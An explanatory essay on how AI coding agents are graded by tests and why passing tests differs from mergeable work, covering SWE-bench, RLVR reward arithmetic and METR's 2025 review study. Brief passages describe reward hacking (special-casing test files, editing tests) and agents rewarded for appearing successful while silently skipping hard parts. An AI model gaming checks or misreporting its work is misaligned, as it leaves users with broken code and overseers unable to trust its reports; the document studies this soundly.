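# Judging When AI Agent Work Is Good Enough, Beyond Passing Automated Checks

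## How agent work is checked, and what the checks leave out

An AI agent is a language model that works through many steps with tools, such as a terminal or a text editor, until it submits a result. Methods for checking agents' work are most developed in software, where an automated grader, usually a set of tests, marks the result as pass or fail without a human reading it. These results are easy to collect and count, so AI developers use them both to compare models and to train them. But a pass doesn't establish that the work is good enough to keep, which is what a project's owners care about. An expert can still have several objections to code that passes every test.

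### One task, from issue to merge

In this invented example, a small open-source library reads spreadsheet files. Its code is kept in a repository, a shared store that also holds every earlier version, and a few maintainers decide which changes to accept. A user opens an issue, which is a public note that reports a bug or requests a feature. The user writes that the function `read_table` crashes on an empty file and should return an empty table.

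A human contributor would copy the repository, change the faulty lines and submit the change as a pull request (PR), a proposal to add it to the project. *For Coding Agents, the Repository Matters* (2026) describes how the project's integrators then review the PR and either merge or close it. Projects also add their own rules. For example, scikit-learn, a Python library for machine learning, advises anyone planning a non-trivial feature to open an issue first and hear what the core developers think.

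An agent follows nearly the same process. It works through a harness, the software that gives the model tools, runs its commands and decides when a run ends. The harness places the agent in a copy of the repository and supplies the text of the issue. In August 2025, METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, published the full instructions for one such set-up in its *Research Update*. The agent should search the repository for context, write a fix, test it and open a pull request with evidence that the fix works. It should then download its own patch (the file that lists the changed lines) and compare it with what it meant to do. If something is wrong, it should keep working "until you are satisfied that the changes are correct". The run ends when the agent submits the address of the pull request, and at that point only the agent has judged the work.

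Several automatic checks run on the agent's work. A unit test is a short program that calls one piece of the code with a known input and compares the result with the expected one. For the spreadsheet library, it might open an empty file and check that the table has zero rows. A linter reads the code without running it and flags bad formatting, unused variables and similar mistakes. Continuous integration is a service that rebuilds the project and runs its tests when someone proposes a change. *Initial and Eventual Software Quality Relating to Continuous Integration in GitHub* (2016) reports that continuous integration allows a project to accept more code from more people.

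A contributor can usually see all of these checks. Benchmarks add hidden tests that run only after the agent has submitted its work. Hiding the tests stops the agent from writing code to fit them, but it also means the agent has to work out from the issue and the surrounding code what would count as fixed.

In a real project, a person then reviews the change, a step most benchmarks leave out. At Google, for instance, another engineer has to confirm that the code is appropriate and does what its author claims. The maintainer may ask for corrections, sometimes over several rounds, before merging the change.

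### How SWE-bench Verified grades a patch

To build *SWE-bench*, the best-known benchmark of this kind, Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023) collected about 90,000 pull requests from 12 popular Python repositories. They kept those that maintainers had merged and that both resolved an issue and changed the project's tests. They then ran the new tests before and after the human fix, and kept only the candidates in which at least one test went from failing to passing. That left 2,294 tasks, each with the original human-written change, called the golden patch, as a reference.

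The model receives the issue and the repository as it stood before the fix, and writes a patch. The grader applies the patch and runs two groups of tests. "Fail-to-pass" tests fail on the old code and pass after the human fix, so they check whether the patch solves the problem. "Pass-to-pass" tests pass both before and after the human fix, so they check whether the patch breaks anything that used to work. If any test in either group fails, the task counts as unresolved, with no partial credit. If they all pass, the task counts as resolved, even if the code is ugly.

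SWE-bench Verified is a subset of 500 tasks that human reviewers screened. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) reports that 93 software developers examined 1,699 of the original tasks, three to a task. They rated from 0 to 3 how vague the issue was and how far the fail-to-pass tests would reject valid solutions. OpenAI removed any task that at least one developer rated 2 or higher on either question, and drew the final 500 from the rest.

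Both ratings help keep agents from failing unfairly, but neither measures how easily a bad patch could pass. Annotators could use a free-form field to report tests that were easy to game, and OpenAI removed tasks with major problems of this kind, but annotators weren't required to rate every task for it. So the screening checked more thoroughly for tests that are too strict than for tests that are too weak.

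The tasks are also small. *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?* (Brand and Denain, 2025) reports that annotators expected about 90% of them to take an experienced engineer less than an hour, and that 87% are bug fixes. It also notes that the grader runs only the tests in the files that the original pull request touched, so a patch can break something elsewhere in the repository and still pass.

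OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified in February 2026, citing faulty tests and signs that models had seen the answers in training (OpenAI, *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities*, 2026). Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page now carries the label "Flawed". SWE-Bench Pro, a later and harder benchmark, still uses the same method of taking tasks from the history of repositories and grading them with tests.

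### A patch that passes and should not

Return to the spreadsheet library. The maintainers' own fix checks whether the file is empty and, if so, returns an empty table. An agent hands in this instead:

```python
def read_table(path):
    try:
        return parse(path)
    except Exception:
        return Table(rows=[])
```

The hidden test opens an empty file and finds zero rows. The older tests all read valid files and still pass. The grader marks the task as resolved.

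But the patch catches every error, not just the one in the issue. Damaged files, mistyped file names and files the user has no permission to open used to produce error messages, and now they all produce an empty table. Someone who adds up a month's sales from a damaged file will get zero, with no warning. A maintainer reading those five lines would send them back. Inadequate work that the grader accepts, like this patch, is called a false positive.

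A false negative is adequate work that the grader rejects. Suppose the maintainers decided, while discussing their fix, that an empty file should also trigger the warning "no rows found", and the hidden test checks for those exact words. An agent that correctly returns an empty table but gives no warning would fail, even though the warning wasn't in the issue. OpenAI describes a real case from the original SWE-bench. A user had reported that scikit-learn ignored one of a function's parameters. The test required a deprecation warning (a notice that a feature is being phased out) with wording the developers had agreed on in a discussion the agent could not see.

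Both errors come from using tests for a purpose their writers didn't intend. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* explains that contributors write tests to confirm one specific change, not to define a standard that any valid solution would meet. Contributors also write tests knowing that a reviewer will read the code, so when there is no reviewer, the tests become the only check. Making the tests stricter only partly solves the problem. More tests would catch more bad patches, but Brand and Denain warn that tests which only the golden patch can pass make a task harder, or even impossible, for a model to solve. Audits of widely used benchmarks have found both kinds of error.

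### What reviewers look for beyond behavior

Now suppose the agent narrows its patch so that only an empty file yields an empty table. The behavior is right, but a maintainer may still decline to merge the patch for reasons that no test of `read_table` would detect.

- Tests. The grader's hidden tests do nothing for the project if the agent's own pull request contains none. Without a test for empty files, the next contributor can bring the bug back and not notice.
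- Documentation. Users need to know that an empty file now gives an empty table. scikit-learn's *Contributing* guide expects every public method to have an informative description, with sample usage where appropriate.
- Scope. A patch that fixes the crash and also reformats thirty unrelated files leaves the maintainer with thirty files to read.
- Readability. MIT Open Learning's *Code Review* checklist includes needless complexity, poor names and duplicate code.
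- Fit with the codebase. If the library already has a helper that detects empty files, a second one is a defect even though it works. Google's public guide for reviewers, which Advinans' *What to look for in a code review* reproduces, ranks overall design first, including whether the change belongs in this codebase at all.
- Effect on other code. Another part of the program may have relied on the crash to detect a failed upload. The same guide counts developers who will later have to use the code among its users, alongside the people who run the program.

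For its own comparison of tests with human review, METR sorted concerns like these into five kinds of failure: missing or incorrect core functionality, inadequate tests, missing or substandard documentation, formatting problems, and other quality problems such as brittle or verbose code. A pull request with none of these failures counts as mergeable, meaning it could go into the repository without substantial further work.

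Machines can check some of this. Linters handle formatting well, and continuous integration will catch a broken feature if a test for it exists. METR notes that documentation is harder to check because it is free prose, and it is hard to write a test for the quality of prose. The standard also depends on the project. A large library with hundreds of contributors needs strict conventions to stay workable, while a script that one person will run twice can do without most of them. Whether a patch is mergeable therefore always depends on the repository, and two competent maintainers of the same repository may still disagree about a borderline patch.

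### Producing, recognizing and finishing

Submitting the catch-all patch above does not by itself show that an agent cannot tell good code from bad, because at least three abilities are involved and people often treat them as one.

Producing good work means writing a narrow fix with its test and line of documentation. Recognizing good work means telling whether a finished patch should be merged, whoever wrote it. To decide correctly that its own work is finished, an agent must be able to recognize good work and must also have an accurate record of the run. That record should show whether the tests ran to the end and whether the issue contained a second request that the agent has since forgotten.

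A person can be good at one of these and not another. A good editor may spot the weak chapter in someone else's book but send off her own manuscript a draft too early. Similarly, a model might find the fault at once if asked to review the catch-all patch, yet submit that same patch when nothing in the run prompts it to look again. Quality judgment is the ability to tell whether work is good enough for its purpose, even where no supplied check applies. It matters for recognizing good work and for deciding when work is finished, but it helps an agent produce good work only if the agent uses it while there is still time to change something.

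The evidence covers the three abilities unequally. Most of it is verdicts on delivered work. A rejected pull request, for example, shows that production fell short but not whether the agent could have seen the problem. To study recognition, researchers must give models work to judge and compare their verdicts with those of experts. They must also compare completion claims, in which an agent says a task is done or uses a finish command, with what the agent actually completed to learn about finishing.

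### Falling short and gaming the grader

An agent could also pass the hidden test in a cruder way. If it had somehow learned the name of the test file, it could write a patch that returns an empty table for `empty.csv` and handles every other file as before. Researchers call this reward hacking, which means satisfying the grader without doing the task. Editing the tests would be another form of it.

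METR separated such cases from ordinary failures by checking whether passing runs had written special cases for the tests, and by excluding runs in which the agent had found the human's pull request online. The two can be hard to distinguish by reading the code. The catch-all patch might be a careless attempt at a real fix or a quick way to silence an error, and a maintainer would reject it either way. But the remedies differ, since hiding the tests makes special cases very hard to write but does not prevent missing documentation or a duplicated helper. The main subject here is honest work that falls short, and deliberate exploitation matters mainly where it distorts the count of passes.

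### Time horizon and RLVR

Much of the discussion of agents' progress uses a measure called the time horizon: the length of task, in skilled-human time, at which a model succeeds half the time. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, timed skilled professionals on a range of tasks, ran agents on the same tasks and fitted a curve to each agent's results:

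$p = \sigma\big((\log h - \log t)\,\beta\big)$

Here $p$ is the chance of success, $t$ is the time a human needs, $\beta$ sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. When $t$ equals $h$, the bracket is zero and $p$ is one half, so $h$ is the time horizon. A two-hour horizon describes the difficulty of the task, not how long the agent can work alone, and agents are typically several times faster than people on tasks they complete, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. Kwa and colleagues scored every task automatically, so "success" here means meeting the grader's standard.

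Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) uses automatic checks to train models. A model attempts a problem, a program checks the answer, and training makes the kinds of attempts that pass more likely. The program replaces the reward model, a learned scorer that earlier methods used as a stand-in for human preferences. *Tulu 3* (2024), a paper on training open language models, named the method and applied it to mathematics and to instructions that a program can verify. For code, the check can be a test suite. Tests written to measure agents can therefore also train them, and METR (2026) observes that the same is true of anything a program can grade. If the tests are the only source of reward, the catch-all patch gets as much reward as the careful one, which makes it easy to conclude that such training does not teach models to judge quality.

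## The argument that auto-graded training leaves quality judgment untrained

It takes several steps to get from equal rewards to untrained judgment, and some of them are easier to defend than others. Laid out as premises, the argument is:

1. Much recent training rewards agents for passing automatic checks on short tasks.
2. These checks leave out much of what makes work good.
3. Models don't reliably learn what training doesn't reward.
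4. Longer tasks depend more on what the checks leave out.

If all four hold, progress on short, automatically graded tasks overstates progress on long ones.

### Who makes the argument

Most people who make this argument state only part of it. METR came closest to the full version in August 2025, when it hypothesized that AI systems might be better at work that a program can grade, because RLVR needs a score that a program can compute. That could help explain a puzzle in METR's results. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a time horizon of about an hour, yet AI tools slowed down experienced developers in a METR trial that included many hour-long tasks.

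OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever offered a related explanation to the podcast host Dwarkesh Patel in *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*. He suspects that developers design training tasks with benchmarks in mind, and that models generalize poorly from one kind of task to another. He compared them to a student who becomes one of the best competitive programmers after 10,000 hours of practice, but who would probably have a worse career than a student who did well after 100 hours.

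Andrej Karpathy, another OpenAI co-founder, said in April 2026 that models' taste in code doesn't improve, probably because "it's not part of the RL", according to the transcript in Sequoia Capital's *From Vibe Coding to Agentic Engineering* (2026). He saw "nothing fundamental" preventing improvement and thought the labs just hadn't done it yet. Cosine, which sells a coding agent, likewise argues that developers rarely train models to write maintainable code, but it has a commercial interest in saying so because it advertises its own training as a remedy.

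### What training rewards

There is good evidence that tests dominate agent training. Willison (2025) quotes Karpathy's review of the year, which calls RLVR the "de facto new major stage" in training language models. In *The Verification Horizon* (2026), the Qwen Team, which develops Alibaba's language models, writes that "the vast majority of agent training" relies on test suites to decide whether a task is complete. To make this possible, researchers rewrite tasks to suit the grader and drop tasks that are hard to grade automatically, so the selection of tasks already favors work that tests handle well.

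Published examples fit this description. Together AI trained its coding agent DeepSWE-Preview with reinforcement learning alone, on 4,500 software tasks. *CodeMidas* (2026) describes a training system that rewards agents only for passing tests, with no learned scorer. Many training tasks also come from individual pull requests, as SWE-bench's do, so they tend to be short.

But reinforcement learning is only one part of a model's training. Before it starts, the model is trained on a large amount of human text, including code that maintainers merged and comments explaining why they wanted changes. Developers have also long trained models on human preferences between answers. *Agent-RLVR* (2025) notes that RLVR was the last stage of a longer process in Tulu 3. Even DeepSWE-Preview started from an existing model, Qwen3-32B. A model may therefore have learned a good deal about quality before it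 is first rewarded for passing a test.

Some developers reward more than passing tests. *CodeMidas* describes an earlier method, SWE-RL, that rewards a patch for resembling the human-written one, so a patch can score higher by matching the human patch's structure as well as its behavior. Cognition, a company that builds coding agents, combined tests with rubrics for code quality and an agent that tries the finished product in a browser. *SWE-RM* (2025) adds a learned scorer that judges patches without running them. The Qwen Team has trained models on how its own engineers reacted to a coding assistant, counting replies such as "no, revert it" as rejections.

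The premise therefore holds for "much" training but not all. Outsiders can't easily tell how far it holds for the leading models, and Karpathy's "probably" suggests he was guessing too.

### What the tests leave out

The Qwen Team argues that training relies on tests, even though they miss so much of what maintainers look for, because the alternatives also fall short. A good grader would be easy to run at scale, faithful to what the user wants and hard to fool, but the usual options meet at most two of these criteria. Tests are easy to run at scale and fairly hard to fool, but they "cover only a thin layer of intent". A language model acting as judge can assess more than tests can, but a stronger model can learn to exploit it. Expert reviewers are faithful and hard to fool, but far too slow to grade the number of attempts that training requires.

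How much tests miss depends on who writes them. *Agentic Rubrics as Contextual Verifiers for SWE Agents* (2026) reports that rubrics flagged unnecessary edits and missing edge cases in patches that had passed their tests. A better test could have caught the missing edge cases, but the unnecessary edits would have been harder to test for.

Luu, in *Agentic test processes, LLM benchmarks, and other notes on agentic coding*, describes working at a chip company where engineers trusted their tests enough to review code only when somebody wanted a second opinion. The company shipped fewer than one significant user-visible bug a year. This is a counterexample to the idea that only a reader can establish that code works. But Luu credits this result to people who specialize in testing for many years, and few benchmark tasks come with tests of that standard. A low bug count also doesn't show whether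 the code was easy to change.

### How equal rewards arise

As an invented example, suppose a model attempts the `read_table` issue eight times, and five attempts pass. Each pass earns a reward of 1 and each failure earns 0, so the average reward is 5/8, or 0.625.

A widely used training method, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), compares each attempt with the rest of its group. In the simplest form, an attempt's advantage is its reward minus the group average:

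$A_i = r_i - \bar{r}$

A positive advantage makes the model more likely to repeat what it did in that attempt, and a negative one makes it less likely. Here every pass, including the catch-all patch, gets 1 − 0.625 = +0.375, and every failure gets −0.625. GRPO normally also rescales the advantages by how widely the rewards vary within the group, but all passes still get the same advantage.

The advantage applies to the whole attempt, not just the finished patch. In another interview with Patel, Karpathy complained that when an attempt reaches the right answer, training reinforces every step that led there, including the wrong turns. *Beyond Verifiable Rewards* (2026) describes the same problem in coding agents, where bad steps persist if the agent corrects them before the end.

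Now suppose a reviewer scores each passing patch for quality from 0 to 1 and adds 0.4 times that score to its reward. If two patches are clean (1), one is middling (0.5) and two are unreadable (0), the average reward rises to 0.75.

| Attempts | Reward, tests only | Advantage, tests only | Reward with quality score | Advantage with quality score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 clean passes | 1 | +0.375 | 1.4 | +0.65 |
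| 1 middling pass | 1 | +0.375 | 1.2 | +0.45 |
| 2 unreadable passes | 1 | +0.375 | 1.0 | +0.25 |
| 3 failures | 0 | −0.625 | 0 | −0.75 |

Clean patches now get more than twice the advantage of unreadable ones. But unreadable patches still have a positive advantage, so training makes them more likely. Their advantage would be negative in this group only if the bonus for a clean patch were more than 1.2, which is larger than the reward for passing.

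But if all eight attempts pass, using tests alone gives every attempt an advantage of zero, and the model learns nothing from the group. (*CodeMidas* excludes such groups by keeping only tasks that produce both successes and failures.) With the quality score, if four of the passing attempts were clean and four unreadable, the clean ones would get an advantage of +0.2 and the unreadable ones −0.2. A quality score therefore makes the most difference on tasks that the model can already solve.

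Researchers have tried similar rewards. *Reward Engineering for Software Tasks* (2026), a survey, describes a method that adds a preference score only after the code has run successfully, so failing code earns nothing extra for elegance. In *Beyond Binary Verifiable Rewards*, Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) have the model compare pairs of its own attempts at a task, where both attempts passed or both failed. They turn the results into a small bonus, limited so that every passing attempt still ranks above every failing one. Their comparisons concern how the agent debugged, though, not whether a maintainer would want the patch.

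Agents can also learn to raise a quality score without improving their work. When the Qwen Team trained models to build web pages using scores from judges that looked only at code and screenshots, the models learned to raise their scores by writing longer and longer code.

### Whether models learn what training doesn't reward

Tests can teach an agent about quality even though all passing patches earn the same reward, provided that clean attempts pass more often than unreadable ones. They may well do so, because an agent that writes a clear function can more easily find its own mistake before submitting.

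Suppose that half of the model's attempts are clean and half are unreadable, and that 70% of the clean attempts pass, compared with 55% of the unreadable ones. The overall pass rate is still 62.5%, but a clean attempt now has an average advantage of 0.70 − 0.625 = +0.075, and an unreadable one has an average advantage of −0.075. Over many tasks, training on test results alone would favor clean code.

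Training can also favor patches that catch every exception, since this is an easy way to avoid a crash during a test and such patches may pass slightly more often. Karpathy told Patel that coding models were "way too over-defensive" and kept adding code to catch errors. Test-based rewards could have produced that habit, but the models could also have picked it up from the large amount of cautious production code on the internet.

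A more accurate premise would be that models learn an unrewarded quality only to the extent that it accompanies a rewarded one. The link seems weak for some qualities. In *Teaching Agents to Code Reliably* (2026), training on correctness alone raised agents' verification precision score only from 26.8 to 28.5, while adding a direct reward for verification raised it to 38.4.

### Why modest weaknesses compound

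METR's standard for mergeable work is all-or-nothing. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar rule in Cognition's benchmark. A patch scores zero if it misses a single "blocker", a requirement that a maintainer would insist on before merging.

Rules like these are harsh on an agent that is fairly good at everything. Suppose there are five criteria, the agent meets each of them 80% of the time, and success on one has no bearing on the others. The chance of meeting all five is

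$0.8^5 \approx 0.33$

so only about a third of its work is mergeable. Small improvements compound too. If the agent met each criterion 95% of the time, about 77% of its work would be mergeable.

The criteria are unlikely to be independent. A careless attempt may well have both poor tests and poor documentation, and this overlap raises the mergeable share because the failures fall on the same patches. If the same 20% of attempts fail every criterion, the other 80% are mergeable. For a case in between, suppose the five criteria succeed or fail together half the time and are independent the other half. The correlation between any two criteria is then 0.5, and about 56% of the work is mergeable.

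Criteria can also conflict. An agent that adds more tests and documentation changes more files, which may count against it on scope. With a 20% failure rate on each of five criteria, the share of mergeable patches could range from 0%, if no patch failed more than one criterion, to 80%, if the same patches failed all five. The 33% is one point in that range, but it shows that a low merge rate is not by itself evidence of a missing skill, since several ordinary weaknesses can produce the same result.

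### Why longer tasks might depend more on quality

In one task that Lu and colleagues describe, the agent must create a function, `LOG_WARNING`, and use it for every warning in a program. Claude Opus 4.8 consistently used the function for the first line of a long warning and then wrote the remaining lines directly to the error stream. The output is correct, but if someone later changes where `LOG_WARNING` sends its messages, the first line will go to the new place and the rest will still go to the error stream.

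A short task ends before anybody makes that change. In a long task, the agent may make it itself a few hours later. An agent that leaves a harmful flaw in one change out of twenty will look reliable on single changes, but if the flaws are independent, it has only about a 36% chance of making twenty changes in a row without one. It can go back and repair the flaws, but only if it notices them.

Long tasks also leave more implementation details open. The Qwen Team points out that the specification settles few of them, and that tests written in advance can't cover the rest. In September 2026, the programmer Armin Ronacher gave GPT-6 Astra the job of building a variant of Python and let it choose how to organize the work. After 35 hours and about 4 billion tokens, he had a lot of code but, in his judgment, nothing of value. This was one run by one person, and poor judgment of quality is only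 one possible explanation for the result.

A serious objection is that if poor early work causes later failures, tests at the end of a long task indirectly reward quality. In the invented example above, clean attempts passed 15 percentage points more often than unreadable ones. That gap should grow as tasks get longer and the agent has to build on more of its own code. On this view, the remedy is to make auto-graded tasks longer.

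The signal is faint, though. As Sutskever explained to Patel, a model trained in the simplest way learns nothing from an attempt until it ends, and then a single score applies to what may be hundreds of thousands of actions. A bad name chosen in the first hour and a lucky fix in the tenth get the same credit. With enough attempts the average should still favor good work, but long attempts are expensive. This kind of training also rewards only the qualities that affect the agent before the run ends, so it gives no credit for documentation that would help a new human contributor next year.

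METR says the premise could also fail if AI systems need documentation and tidy conventions less than people do, because they remember more and type faster. It thinks this is somewhat unlikely, since documentation and conventions generally become more useful as a project grows.

### A strong reading and a weak one

On a strong reading of the argument, quality judgment is a distinct skill that training to pass tests never improves, however high the scores go. On a weak reading, it is only undertrained and would respond to ordinary training, such as a direct reward or better examples.

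Karpathy holds the weak view, while Sutskever leans toward the strong one because he thinks models generalize far worse than people. Patel put a similar choice to Sutskever. Developers could add more kinds of training task until they cover good taste as well as correct answers, or they could ask why a model that is superhuman at coding contests doesn't also become a more tasteful programmer, and look for a method that makes learning carry over to other tasks.

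The two readings predict different things:

| Situation | Strong reading | Weak reading |
|---|---|---|
| Test scores rise | Experts accept the same share of test-passing work as before | Experts accept a growing share, perhaps after a delay |
| Models review finished work | They miss faults that experts see, even when told to look | They find many faults of the kind they leave in their own work |
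| Training rewards quality directly | Models improve on the rewarded criteria but not on unfamiliar projects | Models improve on unfamiliar projects too |
| Tasks get longer | The gap between test results and expert verdicts widens, and newer models don't close it | The gap widens, but newer models narrow it |

The weak reading also changes what "overstates" means in the argument's conclusion. METR suggests that agents may be improving at the softer goals about as fast as at core functionality, but from a lower starting point. If so, scores on short tasks overstate what agents can do today but roughly reflect how fast they are improving.

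Both readings assume that training has neglected quality. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* suggests a more worrying possibility, that weak grading of hard-to-check tasks has rewarded agents for looking successful, for instance by skipping the parts where a failure would be obvious without saying so. More training with the same graders would then make the problem worse, and improvement would depend on how easily someone can check the work. The April 2026 essay gives a 70% chance that the problem will shrink greatly within a year on tasks like its author's, but predicts that similar behavior will persist on tasks where human experts often disagree about the answer.

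## METR's 2025 comparison of tests with manual review

In August 2025, METR tried to find out how much work remains after an agent passes its tests. It gave an agent 18 real issues and graded the results with tests the projects' own contributors had written. The agent passed the tests in 38% of its runs. METR's staff also reviewed a sample of 15 of the agent's pull requests by hand and found that none was mergeable as it stood.

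The agent ran on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an early-2025 model that is now well out of date, so these figures are historical. They are still useful because METR published its instructions, scores and some of the code, so readers can see what the tests missed.

### Why METR ran it

A month earlier, METR had published a randomized trial, *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025). In it, 16 experienced developers completed 246 issues in large open-source projects they already knew well. For each issue, a simulated coin flip determined whether the developer could use AI. When they could, developers mostly used Cursor Pro, a code editor with a built-in AI agent, and Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

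The developers expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and after the trial they believed it had cut it by 20%. Issues actually took 19% longer when the developers could use AI, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39% longer. Economics experts had forecast a 39% reduction in time, and machine learning experts a 38% reduction.

The trial's result was hard to reconcile with Claude 3.7 Sonnet's time horizon of about an hour. METR (2025) worried that readers would conclude from the trial that AI tools weren't generally useful, just after its own research had shown them completing one- to two-hour tasks.

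One possible explanation is that the two measurements stop at different points. Time-horizon tasks end at the automated grader, while developers in the trial also counted the time they spent on changes a reviewer had asked for. The time horizon therefore leaves out any work needed to satisfy a reviewer after the tests pass.

The trial offers some support for this answer. Developers accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions, and most said they made major changes to clean up its code. But reviewing and cleaning up AI output took only about 9% of their time. Even without that work, they would have been roughly 8% slower with AI than without it, so Becker and colleagues also point to other causes, such as the size of the projects and how well the developers knew them.

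### How the comparison worked

The 18 issues came from two of the repositories in the trial. Fifteen were from stdlib-js, a JavaScript library with about 8 million lines of code, and three were from hypothesis, a Python testing library with about 100,000. The human maintainers had taken between 20 minutes and four hours on each issue, with an average of 1.3 hours. METR used only issues whose human fix came with unit tests, starting with the shortest.

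These changes were still large compared with those in most benchmarks. They averaged over 500 lines, versus about 17 in the SWE-bench Verified sample that METR (2026) used for a larger follow-up study.

METR prepared a working copy of the repository for each issue, so the agent didn't have to install anything. It also read the issues to make sure that solving them required no private knowledge. The harness was basic. The model took an action, saw the result and chose the next one, without ever seeing the tests.

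METR spent a few hours refining the agent's instructions. Besides the steps described earlier, they told it to run any linters the project had and to add its testing scripts to the pull request. They didn't mention documentation.

For the manual review, METR picked one run per issue at random but didn't have time to review three of the issues. The reviewers checked each pull request for METR's five categories of failure.

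### What the reviewers found

The 38% pass rate has a margin of 19 percentage points either way. Among the 15 runs that METR reviewed, 4 passed the tests and 11 failed. METR reports the failures as percentages, which convert to these counts:

| Kind of failure | Passed the tests (4) | Failed the tests (11) |
|---|---|---|
| Core functionality missing or wrong | 1 (25%) | 11 (100%) |
| Inadequate tests | 4 (100%) | 10 (91%) |
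| Missing or substandard documentation | 3 (75%) | 8 of 9 (89%) |
| Formatting, linting or typing problems | 3 (75%) | 8 (73%) |
| Other code quality problems | 2 (50%) | 7 (64%) |

(Two of the tasks needed no documentation, so METR left them out of that row.)

One passing pull request had a fault in its core functionality that the tests missed. In the other three, the code did what the issue asked, but the reviewers objected to other aspects of the pull request.

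A somewhat more lenient rule than METR's all-or-nothing one would have given the same result. Each of the 15 pull requests had at least three of the five kinds of failure, so a project could have waived any two requirements and still had to send them all back.

The instructions told the agent to run the project's linters, yet 11 of the 15 pull requests had formatting, linting or typing problems. The documentation failures are less informative than these problems, since nobody had asked for documentation and an extra line in the instructions might have prevented some of them.

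Pull requests that passed the tests had about the same failure rates as those that didn't, except on core functionality. METR thinks this suggests that passing the tests is only weakly linked to meeting a project's other standards. If so, rewarding agents for passing tests would do little to teach them those standards. But the table compares attempts at different issues, while methods such as GRPO compare attempts at the same issue. On any given issue, clean attempts could still pass more often than messy ones. With only four passing runs, a moderate link would also be easy to miss.

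### How much repair the work needed

METR estimated that a person would need an average of 42 minutes to make each of the 15 pull requests mergeable. The four that passed the tests would need an average of 26 minutes, about a third of the time a maintainer had needed for the whole task. That works out to an average of about 48 minutes for the eleven that failed. METR calls these estimates very rough, and the people who made them hadn't written the original fixes.

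Taken literally, these repair times don't explain the slowdown in the trial. If a maintainer needs 78 minutes to do an issue from scratch and 42 minutes to repair the agent's attempt, the agent saves 36 minutes, before counting the time spent writing instructions, waiting and reading the result. For the work to be 19% slower, those steps would have to take about 51 minutes per issue. They might take that long in unfamiliar code, but the trial's developers knew their projects well. They also worked alongside the AI in an editor, while this agent worked alone. The need to repair the AI's unfinished work makes the slowdown less surprising, but it is probably only part of the cause.

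### Three pull requests up close

One stdlib-js issue was a request for a function called `sliceGraphemeClusters`, which extracts part of a string without splitting visible characters. A single visible character, such as a family emoji, may be stored as several characters, and JavaScript's ordinary slicing function can split it. The maintainers' 26 tests cover emoji with different skin tones, Hindi and Chinese text, negative positions and empty strings. The agent's function passed them all, and METR judged it functionally identical to the human-written one.

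The function first has to know how many visible characters the string contains. The library already has a helper for this, which the human version calls. The agent wrote its own:

```js
// Human version
numClusters = numGraphemeClusters( str );

// Agent's version
breaks = findAllBreaks( str );   // a new helper
count = breaks.length + 1;
```

The agent then checks whether `count` is zero, which is impossible because the previous line adds one to it. It also checks the type of each argument, which METR considered redundant. None of this changes the result, so no test of the function's behavior would detect it, but the project would have a second helper to maintain. The pull request also lacked adequate tests and documentation and had formatting problems.

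In the hypothesis library, by contrast, the tests caught a real fault. The library generates random examples of a given type of data, which programmers use to test their own code. Python lets programmers give a type a second name, or alias, such as `Point` for a pair of numbers. hypothesis could generate pairs of numbers but raised an error when asked for a `Point`. Slightly simplified, the two fixes were:

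```python
# Agent's version
if is_alias(thing):
    return examples_of(thing.__value__)

# Human version
if is_alias(thing):
    if thing in custom_rules:
        return custom_rules[thing]
    return examples_of(thing.__value__)
```

Both versions look up the type behind the alias and generate examples of it. But users can also register their own rule for generating examples of a type. If a user defines `A` as an alias for whole numbers and registers a rule that `A` always produces the letter "a", the human version follows the rule, but the agent's version still produces whole numbers. Two of the maintainers' tests check for this, and the agent's version failed both.

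METR found no formatting or other code quality problems in this patch. A reviewer could easily approve its two lines because the fault is an omission, so manual review can't simply replace tests. The pull request also lacked adequate tests of its own, even though a maintainer had named the file for them in a comment on the issue.

In a third case, METR's reviewer wasn't sure which behavior was correct. The issue asked for a function that runs a given piece of code on each element of an array. The agent's version skips empty slots and returns the array when it finishes, while the human version does neither. The issue didn't specify either behavior, and the tests didn't cover them. METR recorded no failure of core functionality but marked down the tests, documentation and formatting.

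The repair estimates for these three don't match the test results. The `sliceGraphemeClusters` pull request had four kinds of failure, the most of any that passed its tests, but it needed the least repair, at 15 minutes. The alias fix failed its tests but needed 20 minutes, less than the array function, which passed and needed 30.

### How much 15 pull requests can show

A result of zero doesn't mean that the true rate is zero. Suppose a share $p$ of the agent's pull requests were mergeable, and each one were independent of the others. The chance of finding none in a sample of $n$ would be $(1-p)^n$. Setting that chance to 5% and solving for $p$ gives the highest rate that is still compatible with the result at 95% confidence:

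$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}$

None of the four pull requests that passed the tests was mergeable, so the one-sided 95% upper confidence limit on the mergeable share is about 53%. If half of the agent's test-passing work had been mergeable, METR would still have had a one in sixteen chance of seeing none in a sample of four. For all 15 pull requests, the limit is about 18%.

METR's *Progress Report* (2025) says that the agent's code "very rarely passed manual review". That is reasonable for all 15 together but would be too strong for the four that passed the tests. METR's first chart went further, showing an interval of zero to zero, which METR corrected on August 13.

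These limits assume independent cases, but the cases here aren't fully independent because at least 12 of the 15 pull requests went to the same repository, stdlib-js. If the agent misunderstood that project's conventions, the same fault could appear repeatedly. The limits therefore understate the uncertainty about other projects.

The review had weaknesses too. METR's staff were not maintainers of either project, and they knew that an AI had written the code. They also didn't review any human pull requests the same way, so we can't tell how many of those would have met the standard. METR's larger study used actual maintainers, hid who had written each patch and included human patches for comparison.

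Both repositories also have unusually high standards, and METR expects agents would do better on tests, documentation and formatting in projects with looser ones. Requiring human-written tests may have favored clearly defined issues, which could make the agent's pass rate higher than it would be on typical work.

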